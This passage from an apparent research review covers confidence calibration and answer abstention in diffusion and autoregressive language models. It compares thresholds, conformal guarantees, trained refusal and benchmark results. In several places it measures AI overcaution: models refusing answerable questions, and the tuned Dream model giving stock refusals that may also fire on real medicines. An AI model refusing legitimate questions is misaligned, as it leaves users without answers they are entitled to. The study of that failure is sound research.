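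The paper's most important omission is a comparison between BAYESER and temperature scaling. Averaging over varied weights flattens the probabilities, much as a high temperature does. On MBPP, if the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell from about 87% to 73% while accuracy barely changed. A temperature fitted to the threshold sampler's scores could have produced a similar drop with almost no extra computation. BAYESER already needs training problems to estimate its weight distribution, and the temperature could have been fitted on the same problems, since their answers are known. BAYESER's Brier score on MBPP is also 0.256, slightly worse than the 0.245 from giving every program a confidence of 56.7%, the average accuracy.

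## Declining to answer

A better confidence score prevents an error only if the system uses it to keep a wrong answer from the user. The system can withhold the answer, with a separate program discarding what the model wrote if the answer's confidence score is below a threshold. Or the model can refuse by writing "I don't know". Research on autoregressive models covers both methods, but nearly all the evidence on diffusion models concerns withholding.

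### What withholding and refusal need

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs three, and declining scores zero. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75.

LLaDA solves 62.9% of GSM8K problems, so if it answered all of them it would score 0.629 − 3 × 0.371 = −0.48 points per problem, which is worse than never answering. Its raw confidence gives limited protection because it averages about 94%. On the problems Li and colleagues used for calibration, four fifths of LLaDA's scores were above 0.95. Applying the 75% rule to the raw scores would therefore withhold at most about a fifth of the answers. Even if all of those were wrong, about 17 of every 100 problems would still get a wrong answer.

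A better threshold can be found from answers whose correctness is already known. One sorts them by confidence, calculates the total score at every possible cutoff, and keeps the cutoff with the highest score. This requires good ranking but not calibration. For example, the earlier Model A had six right answers at 0.95 and four wrong ones at 0.90. With the 75% rule it answers everything and scores −0.6 per question, but with a cutoff of 0.93 it scores 0.6. Model B is perfectly calibrated but gives every answer 0.60, so its best score is zero, which it gets by declining every question.

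Written refusals have no adjustable threshold, so they work only if the model's probabilities favour a refusal over an answer when the answer would be wrong. But a written refusal can include a reason. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A threshold might block an invented dose, but the model can ask for the weight only in a written reply.

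### Withholding on GSM8K

LLaDA's confidence is better than Qwen2.5-7B's at ranking correct GSM8K answers above wrong ones, but a user who withholds the least certain answers will still see fewer errors with Qwen on average. Li and colleagues measured this with the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among the released answers averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of answers released), so lower is better. The table compares the measured areas with the areas expected from withholding answers at random and from withholding all the wrong answers first, which can both be calculated from each model's accuracy.

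| | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Area, random order | 0.371 | 0.202 |
| Area, order by confidence | 0.176 | 0.144 |
| Area, ideal order | 0.079 | 0.022 |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 0.67 | 0.32 |

Declining to answer when confidence is low gives LLaDA two thirds of the possible improvement and Qwen one third, but Qwen still performs better because it starts with far fewer errors. Temperature scaling leaves both areas unchanged.

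The area averages over uses for which different models may be better. When the models answer everything, their error rates differ by 0.169, but the average difference over all levels of coverage is only 0.032. The gap must therefore shrink quickly as the models withhold more answers, and LLaDA may have the lower error rate when only a small share of answers is released. With the three-to-one penalty, Qwen scores 0.19 points per problem by answering everything, whereas LLaDA has to withhold some answers to avoid a negative score.

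There is a minimum to how many. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of abstention in database queries, cites a proof by Kotte that a method with a distribution-free guarantee must withhold at least a fraction

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the answers when the model's error rate is $\mu$ and the target error rate is a lower value $\alpha$. The same minimum applies to a perfect score that withholds only wrong answers, since it has to remove enough of them to bring the rate down to $\alpha$. Breaking even with a three-to-one penalty requires an error rate of at most 25%, so LLaDA must withhold at least 16% of its answers. For an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 34% for LLaDA and 16% for Qwen, and a real confidence score will have to withhold more.

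The last row of the table is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) computed over the whole curve. The PRR is designed to remove the effect of accuracy, so it can be higher for the model that leaves the user with more errors. The D-CoCoA results and other PRR comparisons therefore show how well a score sorts one model's answers, not which model is safer to use. They also measure only the withholding of answers already generated, because the model first answers every question. If the model writes "I don't know", the grader counts that as an answer, probably a wrong one, so a confident refusal would lower the PRR.

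### Guarantees on the error rate

A threshold fitted on a few hundred answers may perform well on them partly by chance. Conformal methods allow for this by choosing a threshold strict enough to keep the expected error below a target, whatever the distribution of the data. They assume the new questions come from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

The guarantee depends on which error rate the method controls. According to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), one earlier approach limits the chance that the system both answers and is wrong. A system that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong meets a 5% limit of this kind, although half of the answers users see are wrong. The methods in that paper and in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead aim to control the error rate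 among the answers users see.

In principle, these methods could use commitment confidence or any other score from a diffusion model, though no published study appears to have tried this. If the score ranked answers poorly, the methods could guarantee a strict target only by withholding almost all of them.

### Refusal in autoregressive models

AbstentionBench, a good starting point for research on refusal, combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer or no single right answer. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, leave out necessary information, or are unclear about what the user wants. For one dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in GSM8K problems, so the model might see only "How many apples are left?" They also included answerable questions to detect models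 that refuse too often.

Across 20 language models, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on another. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Training for reasoning reduced how often models appropriately declined by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute rates are out of date. The program that identified refusals agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

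*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this gap just before the model writes its first token. They divided the vocabulary into refusing tokens, which typically begin a refusal, and answering tokens, which are all the others. Their commit-abstain margin is the highest score (logit) among the answering tokens minus the highest among the refusing tokens. In one example, an unanswerable question had a margin of 3.25, so the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top refusing token.

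In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. In 97.6% of cases, its sign matched what the model then did. However, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, meaning the model leaned towards answering them. This share ranged from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that control the margin by learning which ones they could switch off without affecting it. About 5% of the parts mattered in a typical model. Those that push the model towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push it towards refusing act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier using the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and refusing 12.2 percentage points more often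 than the margin did. These models therefore contain usable information about answerability that their output doesn't fully reflect.

### Training a model to refuse

Reinforcement learning can increase refusals, but the reward determines which kind of ignorance the model learns to admit. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, a refusal earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly identified what was missing, and an answer earned nothing. The table shows the results on their test set:

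| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless refusal | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
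| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while refusals of answerable ones rose by only 1.6 points. But five examples in the prompt produced most of the same increase, so much of the original model's failure was probably due to a prompt that didn't show what kind of reply was wanted. The gain was smaller on SelfAware, a set of questions that the model hadn't trained on, where refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%.

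The reward doesn't train the model to refuse solvable problems that it can't solve. On an answerable question, a wrong guess loses no points and a refusal loses one. Even if the model has no chance of answering correctly and would always give the right reason for refusing, it should refuse only if the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. If it can't give the right reason, the required probability rises to 77%. Under the three-to-one payoff, the model should instead refuse any question that it is less than 75% sure of.

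Two studies from October 2026 compare trained refusal with withholding on questions that do have answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a payoff in which a right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one costs $\tau$ and a refusal scores zero, so that answering pays only if the chance of being right is above $\tau$. A value of 0.75 gives the three-to-one penalty. They tested Qwen3-14B at 0.65 and 0.85. The table shows averages over the two values, except that the error rate pools all the answers given:

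| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that states the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Trained refusal, best of four variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Withholding by raw P(True) | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Withholding by calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
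| Withholding by a trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

Raw and calibrated P(True) rank the answers identically, so the difference between a loss and a small gain on TriviaQA comes only from the level of confidence. Overconfidence causes the same problem here as with LLaDA. The selector is a separate copy of the model, trained on 8,000 answers to judge which are right. It ranked answers better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.779, and let the system answer more questions with fewer errors.

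The selector and the calibration came from TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, every method scored worse than refusing every question. Results for trained refusal varied between training runs. Each run used only 504 questions, so the experiment doesn't show that larger-scale training would fail.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why trained refusal works when it does. A model that declines more questions usually makes fewer errors, regardless of how well it chooses them, so the paper compares methods that answer the same share of questions. One of these is TruthRL, which rewards right answers with 1, refusals with 0 and wrong answers with −1. Of the questions that TruthRL models declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. Withholding the original model's answers based on semantic entropy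 gave almost the same figure, 84.6%, while using token probability gave 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and used a probe on the hidden states to decide which answers to withhold. Averaged over three models and three datasets, this method, TAPS, had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's when both answered the same share of questions. TAPS did better only on Qwen3-8B and was slightly worse on the other two models. But the share of questions it answers is easier to adjust, since that takes only a new threshold. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for refusal usually changed that share by less than 5 percentage points.

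This recipe could suit diffusion models, since probes on their hidden states already predict errors and accuracy is LLaDA's limiting factor on GSM8K. The probe would have to be trained after the accuracy training, because that training often weakened the confidence signals in Zhang and colleagues' models.

### Refusal in diffusion models

The main evidence on written refusal in diffusion models comes from Guo and Tan's hallucination tests. For the questions about things that don't exist, they made up 2,000 names of species and medicines by recombining real ones. They also recorded how often the models refused the short Wikipedia questions, which do have answers. The table shows each autoregressive model's refusal rate, followed by that of its diffusion partner. LLaDA2.0-mini was developed from Ling-mini-2.0, and Fast-dLLM v2 is a diffusion model built from the tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

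| Pair | Answerable questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B and LLaDA-8B, base | 28.7%, 21.4% | 26.7%, 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B, base | 18.1%, 27.0% | 6.0%, 1.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B and LLaDA-8B, tuned | 10.9%, 11.6% | 3.7%, 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B, tuned | 18.8%, 11.3% | 20.5%, 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Fast-dLLM v2, tuned | 18.8%, 2.3% | 20.5%, 21.4% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 and LLaDA2.0-mini, tuned | 4.8%, 5.9% | 19.8%, 60.8% |

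Unlike the base diffusion models, the tuned ones declined to answer questions about invented things more often than their autoregressive counterparts in all four pairs, though by less than a point for Fast-dLLM v2. The tuned LLaDA's result is doubtful because it is identical to the base model's, which could be a copying error.

The high rate for the tuned Dream is weak evidence that it recognises invented names. Many of its replies were stock refusals to discuss medicines, which it might also give for a real medicine, but the test included no real medicines for comparison. On long questions about real Wikipedia topics, Dream also refused nearly every time or returned nothing.

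LLaDA2.0-mini refused 60.8% of the prompts with invented names but only 5.9% of the answerable questions. Guo and Tan note that it relied on fixed phrases, with 564 of its 1,215 refusals containing "As of now, there is no...". They can't tell whether the model is better at detecting what it doesn't know or just learned a stronger habit of refusing during training. The low refusal rate on answerable questions counts against a general habit, but those questions were about specific facts, while the invented names appeared in requests for a description. The model may have learned to be cautious when asked for a description.

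Refusing an answerable question isn't necessarily a mistake. The base LLaDA answered only 3.9% of these questions correctly, so under the three-to-one payoff it would have done better to refuse nearly all of them. Guo and Tan didn't test whether it would have got the refused questions right, so we can't judge its refusals.

Their study doesn't cover questions with missing information or false premises. AbstentionBench covers both but tested no diffusion models. The experiments with Abstain-R1 and the commit-abstain margin used only autoregressive models, as did the two October comparisons. No published study appears to have measured how well a diffusion model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

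It is also unclear at what point a diffusion model becomes committed to refusing. In an autoregressive model, the first token nearly always shows whether the model will refuse. A diffusion sampler can commit a name in the middle of a reply before it fills in the opening words, which would then be unlikely to be "I don't know". Recording the order in which the sampler commits tokens on GSM8K problems with necessary facts removed would show whether this happens. Running Dream and Qwen on the same problems, mixed with the intact versions, would show whether it causes diffusion models to miss appropriate refusals.
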